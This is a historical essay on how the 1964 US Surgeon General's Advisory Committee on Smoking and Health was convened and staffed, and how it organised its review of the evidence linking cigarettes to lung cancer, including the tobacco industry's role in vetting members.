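# How the 1964 Surgeon General's Advisory Committee judged that smoking causes lung cancer

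## Why was a new committee needed in 1962?

In January 1964 the Surgeon General's Advisory Committee on Smoking and Health (the Committee), a group of ten scientists, reported to the US government that cigarette smoking causes lung cancer in men. The Committee had met from November 1962 to December 1963. The Surgeon General is the doctor who heads the Public Health Service (PHS), the federal agency that convened the Committee and supplied its staff. The Committee's report, *Smoking and Health* (the 1964 report), became a landmark in public health, partly for its conclusion and partly because it showed openly how the Committee reasoned from statistics to a judgment about cause. Governments now ask expert panels for comparable judgments on the risks of artificial intelligence, so the Committee's methods are of interest outside medicine.

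Lung cancer had once been rare. In *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, Surgeon General Leroy Burney (1959) reported that the age-adjusted yearly death rate from the disease among white American men rose from 3.8 per 100,000 in 1930 to 31.0 in 1956. Cigarette smoking had also increased. The average American adult smoked 54 cigarettes a year in 1900 and 4,345 in 1963, according to *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024), a first-hand account. Charles LeMaistre and Emmanuel Farber sat on the Committee, and Donald Shopland photocopied articles for it.

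The fact that smoking and lung cancer had risen together was weak evidence that one caused the other. *The Surgeons General and Smoking*, by the PHS historian John Parascandola, quotes the surgeon Evarts Graham's remark that sales of nylon stockings had risen too. Graham then ran a study with Ernst Wynder, a medical student, and came to think that smoking probably was an important factor in lung cancer. He cut down to a pack a day in 1953 and died of lung cancer in 1957.

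### What the studies could show

Graham and Wynder's 1950 study was retrospective, a design now called case-control. Researchers ask patients with the disease and comparable people without it about their past smoking. If the patients smoked more, smoking and the disease are associated, meaning statistically linked, whatever the explanation. The method is quick, but it relies on people's memories and on a fair choice of comparison group.

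In a prospective study, now called a cohort study, researchers record who smokes, then wait and count the deaths. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill did this with 40,701 British physicians. In the results that Burney cites, lung cancer killed 7 per 100,000 non-smokers a year and 166 per 100,000 of those who smoked more than 25 cigarettes a day. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the relative risk, here about 24. E. Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn of the American Cancer Society found a relative risk of about 10 for American men who had smoked only cigarettes.

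Even a large relative risk could be due to a confounder, a third factor that is associated with smoking and itself causes the disease. In the invented figures below, smoking does no harm, but city air kills ten times as many men as country air, and most smokers live in the city.

| | Smokers | Deaths | Non-smokers | Deaths | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 80,000 | 80 | 20,000 | 20 | 1.0 |
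| Country | 20,000 | 2 | 80,000 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Both together | 100,000 | 82 | 100,000 | 28 | 2.9 |

Comparing city smokers with city non-smokers, and country smokers with country non-smokers, shows no difference in risk in the table, although anyone who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that smoking nearly triples it. In the real data, the difference remained after such comparisons. Burney reported that non-smokers had less lung cancer in every controlled study, whether researchers divided people by urban or rural home, industrial occupation or sex.

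The size of the effect also matters. The invented example assumes a very harmful pollutant and a very uneven distribution of smokers, yet it yields a ratio of only 2.9, while the real studies found 10 or more. *The 2014 Surgeon General's Report* (Alberg, Shopland and Cummings, 2014) recounts how scientists who believed smoking was the cause emphasized this difference. They argued that a rival factor would have to be about as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking was, and that nobody had found one that came close.

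But researchers can only sort people by what they have measured. The British statistician Ronald Fisher suspected that an inherited trait disposed people both to smoke and to develop cancer, one version of what became known as the constitutional hypothesis. Sorting people by town or trade could not rule out such a trait.

### Who had already blamed cigarettes

By 1962 several groups had reached much the same conclusion from this evidence. The American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and two government research institutes set up the first American group, the Study Group on Smoking and Health, in June 1956. After six two-day conferences, its members said in 1957 that the evidence established "beyond reasonable doubt" that smoking was "a causative factor" in the rise of epidermoid carcinoma, one type of lung cancer. They thought this was enough for the government to start considering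 public health measures. In the same month, Britain's Medical Research Council said that direct cause and effect was the most reasonable interpretation.

On 12 July 1957, Burney announced that the weight of the evidence increasingly pointed to excessive smoking as "one of the causative factors in lung cancer". Three years earlier, the PHS had conceded only "some evidence of a statistical association", according to the magazine Time. AJMC's *Surgeon General's Smoking and Health Turns 50* points out that Burney did not say how much smoking was excessive.

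The Tobacco Industry Research Committee replied the same day. Cigarette companies had founded it after their executives met in December 1953 to plan a common answer to the cancer studies, as the CDC's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (2014) describes. Its scientific director, the biologist Clarence Cook Little, questioned whether there was enough definitive evidence for a simple cause-and-effect explanation. He added that many experiments in which animals inhaled smoke had failed to produce a single cancer like the most common human kind. He had a point about the animals. Researchers had produced tumours by painting cigarette tar on the skin of mice, but nobody had yet given an animal lung cancer by making it breathe smoke.

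Government doctors did not sound entirely sure either. Two weeks after Burney spoke, John Heller gave an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *The Truth About Smoking and Cancer* (1957). Heller directed the National Cancer Institute, which was part of Burney's service. The lines the editors highlighted included "We don't know why people get lung cancer".

Burney went further in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* on 28 November 1959. He wrote that the weight of evidence implicated smoking, no longer just "excessive" smoking, as "the principal etiological factor" (the main cause) in the increased incidence of lung cancer. He also wrote that no filter or treatment of tobacco had proved effective in materially reducing the hazard, and that stopping helped even after long exposure. He acknowledged more weaknesses in the case than his conclusions suggest. He presented the objections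 of Fisher and of Joseph Berkson, a statistician at the Mayo Clinic who thought it suspicious that smoking was associated with so many unrelated diseases. Burney called his own account of how smoke produces a tumour theoretical, and the animal experiments inconclusive.

Two issues later, on 12 December, the journal's editor, John Talbott, rebutted him. Talbott's editorial, which appears in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *AMA Takes No Stand Against Smoking*, held that the research was insufficient and recommended more. This helped the industry greatly, because American doctors could now see the head of the PHS and the editor of their profession's leading journal disagree in print within two weeks, and neither had the authority to overrule the other. Little, meanwhile, kept calling for more research. In April 1960 he told a cancer association in Rochester, New York, in *A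 Brief Review of the Smoking-Lung Cancer Theory*, that he and his scientific board had been responsible for placing about $3.5 million in grants.

Opponents could object that the American verdicts kept coming from the same people. In 1959 six researchers, including the statistician Jerome Cornfield, published a detailed answer to the critics. They wrote that if the product had been new and had no large industry behind it, its danger "would generally be regarded as beyond dispute". They were probably right. But two of the six, Abraham Lilienfeld and Michael Shimkin, had sat on the 1957 Study Group, and two others, Hammond and Wynder, had run some of the studies under review. The American Cancer Society had paid for Hammond and Horn's work and then helped to sponsor the Study Group. The people who knew the evidence best had naturally formed opinions about it, and this overlap does not show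 that their reasoning was wrong.

The Royal College of Physicians of London, a professional body with no such ties to the American studies, reported in March 1962. Nine specialists under Sir Robert Platt considered eight other explanations for the association between smoking and lung cancer, including inherited susceptibility, alcohol, car exhausts and the survival of people who would once have died of tuberculosis. They thought the simple explanation, that cigarettes cause the disease, fit the evidence better than any of these, according to the summary reprinted in the College's *Forty Fatal Years* (2002). They also listed facts that seemed to count against this conclusion, such as that most smokers never get the disease, and judged that none contradicted it.

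The College also named smoking as a cause of bronchitis and set out seven steps the government could take, including restricting advertising, raising the tax on cigarettes and limiting smoking in public places. A book by LeMaistre and others says the College also attacked the industry's "market freedoms" and urged that smokers be supplied with nicotine products. Neither point is in the summary, so the book's claims on such points need checking. Americans bought 30,000 copies of the College's report within weeks, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Smoke signals*.

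### From a letter to a committee

The Committee grew out of a request for a different body, a presidential commission on smoking policy. On 1 June 1961 the heads of the National Tuberculosis Association, the American Public Health Association, the Cancer Society and the Heart Association wrote to President John F. Kennedy. The last two organisations had sponsored the Study Group. The letter's signatories considered the scientific case already made and asked, "on the basis of the weight of scientific evidence", for a commission that would examine the responsibilities of business, charities and government, and recommend ways to protect the public that would interfere least with "the freedom of industry or the happiness of individuals".

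Kennedy turned them down on 29 June in a letter that officials at the Department of Health, Education and Welfare had drafted. His stated reason was that a new commission would go against his policy of abolishing such bodies. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* (Parascandola, Weed and Dasgupta, 2006) gives a more substantial reason for the administration's reluctance, which is that its health officials thought there was still disagreement about how much lung cancer smoking caused and how much the country could prevent by smoking less.

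The Cancer Society persisted, and in October, according to LeMaistre and colleagues, its board resolved to publish its letters to the President and the Secretary of the department if private approaches failed. This led to a meeting on 4 January 1962 between the four organisations and Luther Terry, who had succeeded Burney as Surgeon General. On 1 February Terry proposed a national commission to assess the evidence, warning his superiors of "many touchy areas" in public relations and of the effect on an important industry. He received no reply, and on 16 April he sent a fuller version, which called for a re-evaluation of Burney's 1959 position and listed seven developments since then. These included the Royal College's report and a request from the Federal Trade Commission, which policed advertising, for technical guidance on how to treat tobacco. Senator Maurine Neuberger of Oregon was pressing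 for action in Congress, where her resolution on smoking attracted six votes.

This proposal was still in the Secretary's office on 23 May, when L. Edgar Prina of the Washington *Evening Star* asked Kennedy about smoking at a press conference. Prina wanted to know whether the President and his health advisers agreed with the findings that linked smoking to cancer and heart disease, and what the government should do about them. "That matter is sensitive enough and the stock market is in sufficient difficulty," Kennedy began, to laughter. He had no answer ready and promised a fuller reply the following week. He then telephoned the department for information.

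On 7 June, two weeks later, Terry announced that he would appoint an expert committee to review all the data, and Kennedy endorsed the plan the same day. LeMaistre and his co-authors admit that nobody can know whether the proposal would have gone forward without Prina's question. Terry had written the proposal weeks earlier, so the question probably affected the timing of the announcement more than its content.

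The four organisations had asked what to do about smoking, but Terry was going to ask again whether it was harmful. Parascandola and colleagues report that campaigners suspected another delaying tactic, but that Terry saw the value of a review beyond reproach. There were signs that the existing reviews had not settled the question. In a 1958 Gallup survey cited in the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*, 44 per cent of Americans believed that smoking caused cancer. In 1962, LeMaistre and colleagues write, only 38 per cent told Gallup that it caused lung cancer. The questions may have been worded differently, but the figures do not suggest that the public was becoming more convinced. The American Medical Association announced in June 1962 that it would appoint its own committee, but dropped the plan because, the *Wall Street Journal* reported, it could not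 enlist enough qualified people.

Terry later gave a plainer reason in his foreword to the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*. He wrote that the 1959 assessment had dealt largely with lung cancer and that much new material had appeared since. This was a fair reason to review heart and bronchial disease, but a weaker one to reopen the question of lung cancer, which the Study Group, the Medical Research Council, Burney, Cornfield's group and the Royal College had all blamed on cigarettes within five years. On 7 June Terry did announce something new. He would consult the tobacco industry, along with health organisations and federal agencies, before he chose the members. Each organisation consulted could veto nominees, and nobody who had publicly taken a side could serve. The ten members would therefore start out knowing less about smoking than the people whose verdict they were checking,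 and they would read many of the same studies, so it was not obvious what they could add.

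## How were the ten members chosen, and who was kept out?

Terry let the interested parties help write the rules before anyone proposed a name. On 24 July 1962 he met representatives of the organisations he had said he would consult. LeMaistre and colleagues list eleven people. The Cancer Society, the Heart Association and the National Tuberculosis Association, which had all signed the 1961 letter to Kennedy, sent one each, as did a college of chest specialists, the Federal Trade Commission, the Food and Drug Administration and the President's science office. The American Medical Association sent two. The other two were George Allen, president of the Tobacco Institute, which handled public relations for the cigarette companies, and Clarence Cook Little of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The 1964 report's list of the organisations present includes the Tobacco Institute but not Little's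 committee, so it understates the industry's representation.

Those at the meeting agreed that the Committee should have about a dozen members, each skilled at interpreting the data in a particular field. They barred anyone who had taken a strong public position, and no member could represent an organisation. In Phase I, the Committee would judge the nature and size of the hazard. Recommendations for action, and the choice of people to make them, would wait until Phase II, since many possible actions lay outside medicine. This made the search easier, because the Committee did not need economists or lawyers to judge the hazard.

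### From 155 names to ten

The organisations brought their nominees to a second meeting on 27 July, and the combined list came to 155 scientists and physicians. According to the 1964 report, the participants compiled the list. The historian Allan Brandt (2009) writes in *The Cigarette Century* that Terry's staff drew it up, but the report's account is more likely, because both the PHS and the industry later referred to candidates the industry had nominated.

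Terry then invited each organisation to strike out any name "for whatever reason" and return the list by 3 August. He appears to have set no limit on how many names an organisation could strike. When the lists came back, 150 names remained.

He left the much larger cut to Peter Hamill, a 36-year-old epidemiologist who had been working on air pollution for the PHS and became the Committee's medical coordinator. Hamill sorted the candidates by field and narrowed the list to 118, then to 69, and then to a small group. He approached this group himself and had the authority to offer a place on the spot.

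In his notes on the selection, which LeMaistre and colleagues reproduce, Hamill put lack of bias first. Every member needed the endorsement of all the organisations consulted, but Hamill also wanted men who were "still very open" on the subject, not merely men who had kept their conclusions to themselves. Next he wanted competence, which he distinguished from prestige, and the ability to argue and to think across disciplines. Kenneth Endicott, the director of the National Cancer Institute, had told him that one candidate was clever enough to contribute "even if he were a shoemaker". Hamill also mixed temperaments, choosing some fiery men and some calm ones.

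For plainly political reasons, he wanted a member from each major section of the country and at least one man whom the tobacco industry's research body had originally recommended. He noted that "we chose two" of the men it had recommended.

Several of the people he wanted refused, among them William Gardner, Henry Kaplan, Mortimer Spiegelman and Walsh McDermott, whom he had hoped would be chairman. Spiegelman suggested the statistician William Cochran in his place. Some eventual members also refused at first. They had already sat on many committees, and colleagues asked them why they wanted "to get mixed up in this mess". Hamill recalled changing their minds by passing on Terry's promise of almost unconditional support.

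Brandt writes that nobody turned down an invitation. Both accounts can be true if an invitation means a letter from Terry, because Hamill settled terms with all ten men before he recommended them. He sent Terry exactly ten names, and Terry approved them all and forwarded them to the White House for Kennedy's approval. In his letter to LeMaistre on 14 September, Terry offered $50 a day plus expenses for work that he thought would take six months, but it took more than twice that long. Terry announced the membership on 28 October and left two places open in case the Committee needed other skills.

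| Member | Post in 1962 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Stanhope Bayne-Jones | Retired; former dean, Yale School of Medicine | Bacteriology; causes of disease in populations |
| Walter Burdette | Head of surgery, University of Utah | Surgery; genetics |
| William Cochran | Professor of statistics, Harvard | Statistics applied to biology |
| Emmanuel Farber | Chairman of pathology, University of Pittsburgh | Experimental and clinical pathology |
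| Louis Fieser | Professor of organic chemistry, Harvard | Chemistry of cancer-causing hydrocarbons |
| Jacob Furth | Professor of pathology, Columbia | Cancer biology |
| John Hickam | Chairman of internal medicine, Indiana University | Heart and lung disease |
| Charles LeMaistre | Professor of internal medicine, University of Texas | Lung disease; preventive medicine |
| Leonard Schuman | Professor of epidemiology, University of Minnesota | Health and the environment |
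| Maurice Seevers | Chairman of pharmacology, University of Michigan | Anaesthetics and habit-forming drugs |

According to the 1964 report, Terry selected all ten members from the final list. According to LeMaistre and colleagues, however, seven came from the original list. Bayne-Jones, Cochran and Hickam seem to have been added later, and the organisations that had compiled the list approved them separately.

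Most of the evidence against cigarettes came from studies of populations, but Schuman was the only epidemiologist on the committee and Cochran the only statistician. The other eight had made their careers in laboratories, hospitals and medical schools. The industry tended to dismiss the case against smoking as mere statistics, which would be harder if pathologists and a chemist had also accepted it. But the choice of members also meant that few of them could draw on experience of similar work when judging the most important studies.

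### What the industry did with its veto

The 1964 report does not record who vetoed whom. Eugene Guthrie, who took over from Hamill as head of the staff in 1963, recalled in an interview for the Lyndon B. Johnson Library that each side could "blackball anyone they wished" (Guthrie 1990). But he had not taken part in the selection, and he misremembered the Committee as having twelve or fourteen members. His interview is decent evidence of how the staff understood the veto, but not of how anyone used it.

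LeMaistre and colleagues report that only five of the 155 names were removed from the list and that, by Hamill's account, the tobacco representatives vetoed none of them. They describe the five as people who "failed to meet the criteria". If that is accurate, the five may have been removed because they had taken a public position on smoking, and perhaps nobody needed to use the veto in that round.

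Donald Shopland gave the same account to the Cancer History Project at the report's sixtieth anniversary, adding that someone other than the industry had removed the five. His account is not independent confirmation, because he joined the staff full-time in August 1963, a year after the screening, and knew about it only because he and his co-authors had asked Hamill.

Brandt's account, which comes from the industry's own files, is different. Stanley Temko, a lawyer for the Tobacco Institute, reviewed the prospective members and passed their names to Little and to Ed Jacob, another industry lawyer. They "shot down" Clayton Loosli, a pathologist at the University of Chicago, because they understood that "he has become a nonsmoker". After Little consulted Jacob and Allen, they agreed to oppose Esmond Long because of his association with the American Cancer Society, and not to object to Cochran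 or Bayne-Jones. Neither Loosli nor Long served.

These accounts can partly be reconciled. Brandt reports the objections to Loosli and Long alongside the discussion of Cochran and Bayne-Jones, two of the three men who seem to have been added after the original list. If the industry's lawyers were looking at a later batch of names, Hamill could be right that they struck nobody from the 155, but the industry would still have kept people off the Committee. Or Hamill may not have counted an informal objection as a veto.

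Where the accounts conflict, Brandt's deserves more weight, because it rests on what the industry's people wrote at the time and because Hamill thought well of them. After meeting Little in 1963, Hamill wrote that he was "one of the most estimable men I have ever met". Brandt considers Hamill strikingly naive about the industry's motives.

The number of vetoes is a poor measure of influence. An organisation that expects others to strike a candidate will not bother to nominate him. The public-position rule had also already excluded the scientists the industry had most reason to fear. And the screening removed only five names, while Hamill left out about 140, so a friendly conversation with Hamill probably gave an organisation more influence than the right to strike names.

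Brandt found that Hamill frequently consulted the industry's Robert Hockett, Little's deputy, about prospective members. Hockett reported that Hamill had promised that "one of our nominees, and probably two, will be on the commission". Hockett's account closely matches Hamill's own notes, and the two men had no common reason to invent it, so it is fairly safe to conclude that Hamill set out to include an industry nominee.

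It is less certain that both of the industry's nominees served. Hamill's notes mention Spiegelman as one of the men he had recommended, so he must have written them before Spiegelman withdrew, and one of the industry's nominees may have dropped out as well. Neither the notes nor Brandt's account identifies the two nominees. An industry nominee also had to be acceptable to the Cancer Society, which had the same veto as the Tobacco Institute. That veto would have ruled out an obvious partisan, but not someone whose sympathies were unknown.

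### Smokers, and a chemist with a tobacco client

Five members smoked and five did not, according to Brandt, who presents this as careful balancing. It may have been chance, since smoking does not appear among the criteria in Hamill's notes, and LeMaistre and colleagues say that many people criticised the PHS for not disqualifying tobacco users. The industry evidently cared about smoking habits, since it objected to Loosli for having given up smoking.

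Fieser was the heaviest smoker, at up to four packs a day during the meetings. Newsweek's *Smoking and Health: The U.S. Decision* (1963) described him lighting a cigarette at the Committee's table while LeMaistre puffed on a pipe and Furth smoked a cigar. Guthrie remembered three members who were practically chain-smokers. Shopland thought the members who smoked had a certain bias because, like other smokers at the time, they did not want to believe the evidence.

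Fieser also had the clearest business connection to the tobacco industry. He had consulted for Arthur D. Little, a research firm unconnected with Clarence Cook Little, on its projects for the industry. Brandt reports that many people saw both Fieser and Seevers as sympathetic to the companies, but he cites no contract with or payment to Seevers from before the appointment. Suspicion of Seevers matters because the other members later followed him on whether nicotine was addictive, but a reputation for sympathy is weak evidence of a tie. When an interviewer asked Guthrie whether some members were closer to the industry and others to the Cancer Society, he said yes but named nobody.

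Neither the criteria agreed in July nor those Hamill added concerned money. A salaried officer of the Tobacco Institute could not have served, because he would have represented an organisation, but a scientist with a consulting contract could. This was a serious omission. Newsweek reported that by November 1963 the Tobacco Industry Research Committee had given $6.25 million in grants to about 141 researchers, so tobacco money had reached many of the laboratories where Hamill was likely to look for members.

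### The director who spoke too soon

The PHS was much stricter about opinions, as Herman Kraybill discovered. Kraybill was a scientist at the National Cancer Institute who had worked mainly on nutrition. On 24 August 1962 Terry announced that Kraybill would be the study's executive director, and he was also meant to sit as an eleventh member. Kraybill then told a reporter from his home town that current information "definitely suggests tobacco is a health hazard", and offered a scale of harm to the heart and lungs on which non-smokers scored 1, pipe and cigar smokers 2, and cigarette smokers 6 or 7.

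By 6 September the Tobacco Institute's public relations firm, Hill and Knowlton, had sent the Institute's members a confidential memorandum quoting these remarks. Kraybill had to step down before the Committee met. The memorandum proves that the industry noticed the interview within days, but not that it demanded his removal. The PHS had reason enough to act on its own, because it had just told the public that nobody who had taken a stand would serve.

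Kraybill's statement was milder than his own employer's published position. In 1959, Burney had called smoking the principal cause of the rise in lung cancer. Terry had said in April 1962, in a statement Newsweek later quoted, that cigarette smoking was "a major cause of the increase in cancer of the lung". Endicott had told Congress in February that the PHS considered the evidence strong enough to justify an intensive educational campaign. Terry nevertheless became the Committee's chairman, and Hamill's notes include Endicott's opinion of a candidate.

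Treating Terry differently from Kraybill can be partly defended, because the ten members would judge the evidence, not Terry or his deputy James Hundley, who presided from the time Terry left the first meeting early. But anyone who thought that a declared opinion disqualified a person had as much reason to object to Terry as to Kraybill. It seems more likely that the PHS was protecting the appearance that the question was still open, which Kraybill had damaged at an especially bad time.

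After losing him, the PHS left the post of executive director empty despite Hamill's repeated requests to fill it. Hamill did both jobs until August 1963, when exhaustion and three ruptured discs in his neck forced him to take medical leave.

### The argument over the public-position rule

Four days before Terry announced Kraybill's appointment, David Rutstein, who worked in preventive medicine at Harvard Medical School, wrote to the White House to protest against the rule. He had read that scientists who had taken a stand on smoking would not be eligible, and he thought the government was organising a "popularity contest" instead of a scientific evaluation. "Almost everyone who has been concerned with the problem has taken a stand," he wrote, and he argued that the only sensible course was to choose the best scientists whatever they had said. He feared an American version of Lysenkoism,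 the Soviet doctrine that had subordinated genetics to politics, with commercial interest in place of ideology.

He was right about whom the rule would exclude. It ruled out Richard Doll, of the British physicians study, and all six researchers who wrote the 1959 answer to the critics. Parascandola and colleagues describe those six as leading epidemiologists and biostatisticians. Shopland said that the rule "pretty much eliminated anybody who had done any work" on smoking and health. A researcher could have published data without drawing a conclusion, but few did. Brandt says that Terry excluded people who had published on the issue as well as those who had taken a position.

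A rule that excludes scientists who have declared a position does more damage as the evidence improves. Suppose that 100 scientists have studied a question closely. If the evidence is evenly balanced, perhaps 40 will have declared a position, and a committee can draw on the other 60. If the evidence is strong, perhaps 95 will have declared one, and the remaining five will be unusual. They may have noticed a flaw that the others missed, but they may also be stubborn or afraid of controversy. A selector who does not want to depend on those five has to look for people who have never studied the question, which is roughly what Hamill did.

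The rule was also less even-handed than it looked. It kept out sceptics such as Little and Joseph Berkson, but Brandt describes the scientific sceptics as a relatively small group whose views the industry amplified, so excluding both sides removed many more scientists who thought smoking was harmful than scientists who doubted it. The rule also gave the industry an advantage from keeping the dispute alive. As long as the companies could make the harm of smoking look like an open controversy, a scientist who reported that harm seemed to have taken a side.

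The rule still has much in its favor. Scientists who have announced a conclusion in print have reputations to protect, and may find it hard to concede a valid objection. Earlier American reviews had included people who were judging their own studies, or those of close colleagues. The Royal College of Physicians was open to a similar complaint. The physician Alan Blum, who interviewed Shopland for the Cancer History Project, says that the College's review began when George Godber, England's chief medical officer, lost hope that the government would act and approached Charles Fletcher, who then wrote most of the report. If Blum is right, people who already wanted action on smoking started the British review. Opponents could have used this to attack the report, although it does not make the conclusions any less sound.

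Brandt sees the selection as a mark of Terry's political skill, because Terry expected the industry to attack any unfavourable finding, and the companies could hardly complain about members they had helped approve. Another panel of known experts would probably have reached the same conclusion as the earlier ones, and the industry would have dismissed it in the same way. Rutstein's committee would have determined faster whether cigarettes caused lung cancer, but Terry also needed a verdict that people could not attribute to the members' prior views. The rule made sense for that purpose, whether or not the verdict eventually persuaded the public.

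Rutstein objected that the members would know too little, but other critics suspected that some of them would have a reason to favour one side. Congressman Clark MacGregor wrote to Terry that if the tobacco industry had recommended several of the members, it would suggest a conflict of interest. Nancy Jones of Hopkins, Minnesota, asked how a committee "selected in part from names submitted by the tobacco industry" could be unbiased. The public-position rule was not a response to Rutstein's complaint or to theirs.

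### Opinion, interest and expertise

Having an opinion on a question, a stake in the answer and expertise in the subject are three separate things. Jerome Cornfield, a government statistician, had great expertise and no obvious financial interest, but he had a firm public opinion and so could not serve under Terry's rule. E. Cuyler Hammond also had an opinion and expertise, but he worked for the Cancer Society and had run one of the studies that the Committee would have to assess. Little had a strong opinion and a post with the industry, but he told Newsweek that his scientific field was genetics, not smoking. Fieser had expressed no public opinion and knew a great deal about cancer-causing chemicals. Terry's rule allowed him to serve even though he smoked heavily and had worked on tobacco projects for a consulting firm.

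That result is hard to justify if the aim was impartiality. The rule was at least easy for anyone to check, since a selector can find a published opinion in a library but may never hear of a consulting contract unless he asks. A published opinion does give its author some interest in the outcome, because he would be embarrassed to be wrong, but money and habit can create interests too. Under a better rule, the selectors would have asked candidates about grants, contracts and past employers, and would have worried less about a conclusion someone had reached by studying the evidence than about a payment from one of the parties.

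People who have said nothing publicly about an issue may still have an opinion on it. Hamill understood this, so in addition to reading candidates' publications, he questioned them at their universities about how they thought and worked. He could not have found ten educated American men in 1962 who had no thoughts about cigarettes, but he could look for men who had not yet worked out a position and would have to read the studies before they could defend one.

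### How the missing experts came back

The ten were experts in their own fields, but most of them did not know the research on smoking. Shopland said that they faced about 7,000 studies and spent their first two meetings working out what to do. LeMaistre and colleagues think that not knowing the research helped, because it made the members reluctant to commit early to any method, but two of those authors had been members and had an obvious reason to think so. The lack of specialists did cause difficulties later. Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, wrote the first draft of the chapter on lung cancer, and the Committee had to have it rewritten after other members objected that he had not treated the epidemiology adequately.

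Consultants made up for much of what the Committee lacked. The 1964 report counts 155 of them, coincidentally the same as the number of nominees. Some wrote special reports under contract, and others met the members in seminars or answered their letters. According to Guthrie, specialists reviewed the literature in their own fields and reported to the members, who then examined it further. Some consultants also drafted text.

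The acknowledgements in the Public Health Service's 1964 report include many people who could not have been members. Cornfield, Hammond, William Haenszel and Abraham Lilienfeld were four of the six scientists who had answered the critics in 1959, and studies by Doll and Daniel Horn were part of the evidence. The acknowledgements also include Berkson, who had repeatedly written to Cochran about what he saw as flaws in the statistical argument. Cochran invited him to set out his case in writing, and Cochran and his colleagues reviewed and rejected it.

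This arrangement was much like a trial, in which expert witnesses explain the evidence and jurors with no previous involvement decide what it proves. The scientists Rutstein considered best contributed what they knew but had no vote on the conclusion. This answered much, but not all, of his objection, because someone who knows little about a subject may struggle to tell which of two experts to believe. The members did have time to compare what different experts told them, and Cochran, who knew as much about statistics as any of the witnesses, could test the numerical arguments himself.

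Consultants also identified bias that the ten newcomers could easily have missed. The PHS hoped that a reference book of nearly 1,000 pages, which the tobacco industry had helped to pay for, would save the Committee from going through the older research again. The book summarised more than 6,000 articles published before 1958. The PHS asked numerous consultants to check it, and most of them judged its conclusions biased and recommended it only as a guide to the literature. The members therefore had to look at the older studies themselves.

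Industry experts, also kept off the Committee, contributed in the same way. The acknowledgements list Little, Hockett and Allen, along with six cigarette companies and Charles Kensler, who had worked for years at Arthur D. Little on contracts for the cigarette maker Liggett. The Committee had good reason to hear from them, since the companies knew things about their products that nobody else did. But it now relied for information on people with strong opinions and, in some cases, a great deal of money at stake. The rule that had kept them off the Committee would have little effect unless the ten members did the judging themselves.

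## How did the Committee keep control of its report?

At their first meeting, on 9 and 10 November 1962, the ten members decided to judge the evidence themselves. Hundley, Terry's deputy, spent much of the first day suggesting ways to run the study, but the members liked none of them. He proposed that they talk it over that evening at the Dodge House, where most of them were staying. The next morning Burdette presented a plan on behalf of six members. Staff and contractors would write up matters few people disputed, such as how much tobacco Americans bought, and the members would concentrate on the relation between smoking and each disease.

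### From first draft to agreed chapter

Burdette took on lung cancer, LeMaistre the other lung diseases, Hickam the heart and circulation, Schuman the remaining diseases, and Cochran the overall death rates. Farber and Furth would study how smoking changed lung tissue, Fieser the chemistry of smoke, and Seevers the habit of smoking. The subcommittees overlapped a good deal because Cochran and Schuman had to help wherever a chapter depended on statistics.

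Each member could work as he liked. Hickam read the evidence on heart disease by himself before he consulted outside experts, while LeMaistre brought in a group of lung specialists from the start. The subcommittees drafted the conclusions, and the full Committee then debated and revised them.

Fieser's work on smoke shows how the Committee reviewed a draft. He asked Milton Orchin, a chemist at the University of Cincinnati, to review the literature, and the two wrote a preliminary paper. Several consultants criticised it before the members discussed it in March 1963. LeMaistre and colleagues report that one consultant, Howard Andervont, questioned the claim that only burned tobacco could cause cancer, because Ernst Wynder had produced tumours in mice with an extract of unburned cigarettes. Another, Arnold Seligman, had doubts about the suggestion that filters might make cigarettes less dangerous.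 The Committee accepted the paper and recommended combining it with an overlapping report by Burdette.

The full Committee met nine times, for two to four days each, and spent the last three months mostly revising chapters. Only Cochran took a sabbatical. The others read in the evenings and at weekends, and they agreed not to keep records of their discussions in their university offices. The Committee later admitted that any outline of its procedure would make the work look more orderly than it had been.

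### Observers from other agencies

Terry had invited officials from the Departments of Agriculture and Commerce, the Federal Trade Commission, the Food and Drug Administration and the President's science office to the first meeting. He told the members that these observers would keep their agencies informed of the Committee's progress. With the visitors still in the room, Seevers asked how the discussions could stay secret if people attended to report on them. Hundley said he would try to find a solution.

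He had not found one by January 1963, when the members raised the matter again in private. Bayne-Jones, Hickam and LeMaistre said that the visitors were a security risk and discouraged free discussion, although Schuman thought their presence had some value. Hundley argued that the agencies needed to prepare for Phase II and ended the discussion without a vote. It was 2 July before he wrote to tell the agencies that the meetings would be closed. LeMaistre and colleagues date the full change to August, nine months after Seevers's question.

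The observers did help the Committee, which later publicly described their attendance as an advantage. The members learned from them that the government had almost no power over cigarettes. The Food and Drug Administration could act only if a company made health claims, and the Federal Trade Commission could act only against misleading advertising and labels. But the complaint was reasonable, because scientists would not want the head of the Agriculture Department's tobacco division to write down arguments they were only trying out and might drop the next day.

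### A shortcut through an industry-funded book

Hundley wanted the members to start from the decision their report would inform. He told them that the one question they ultimately had to answer was whether smoking was a serious enough hazard "that action is required". Seevers objected that the word "action" changed their original task. Hundley's approach had some merit, because a panel that knows what depends on its answer can ignore evidence that could not change that answer. But the members took this as an invitation to pick a conclusion and then look for facts to support it. Hundley had also listed, but not recommended, the option of declaring the case settled and issuing a report at once.

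He did propose that they rely on the industry-funded reference book by Larson, Haag and Silvette for research before 1958, and closely study only what had appeared since. Schuman objected before anyone had checked the book for bias. He said that many recent studies relied on assumptions from older ones, and that a cutoff date would leave those assumptions unexamined.

Eleven consultants then reviewed the book, and according to LeMaistre and colleagues, only one of them, the toxicologist Herbert Stokinger, thought it unbiased. He called it "a masterful review". Joseph Fitzgerald, of the PHS's chronic disease division, noticed that the order of the summaries conveyed opinions, particularly on lung cancer and coronary disease. Michael Shimkin of the National Cancer Institute said that the book gave the misleading impression that people had blamed tobacco for every human illness.

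The reviewers were not neutral either. Many of them worked for the PHS, which had blamed cigarettes for lung cancer since 1957, and Shimkin had helped write the 1959 answer to the critics. But the Committee took only the references from the book, so it did not have to decide who was more biased. The National Library of Medicine supplied about 1,100 newer titles.

### What the tobacco companies sent

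The PHS also asked the companies for their own research. Brown and Williamson sent only a letter, and the American Tobacco Company sent five published papers. R. J. Reynolds sent information about smoke's composition that the Committee could already get elsewhere.

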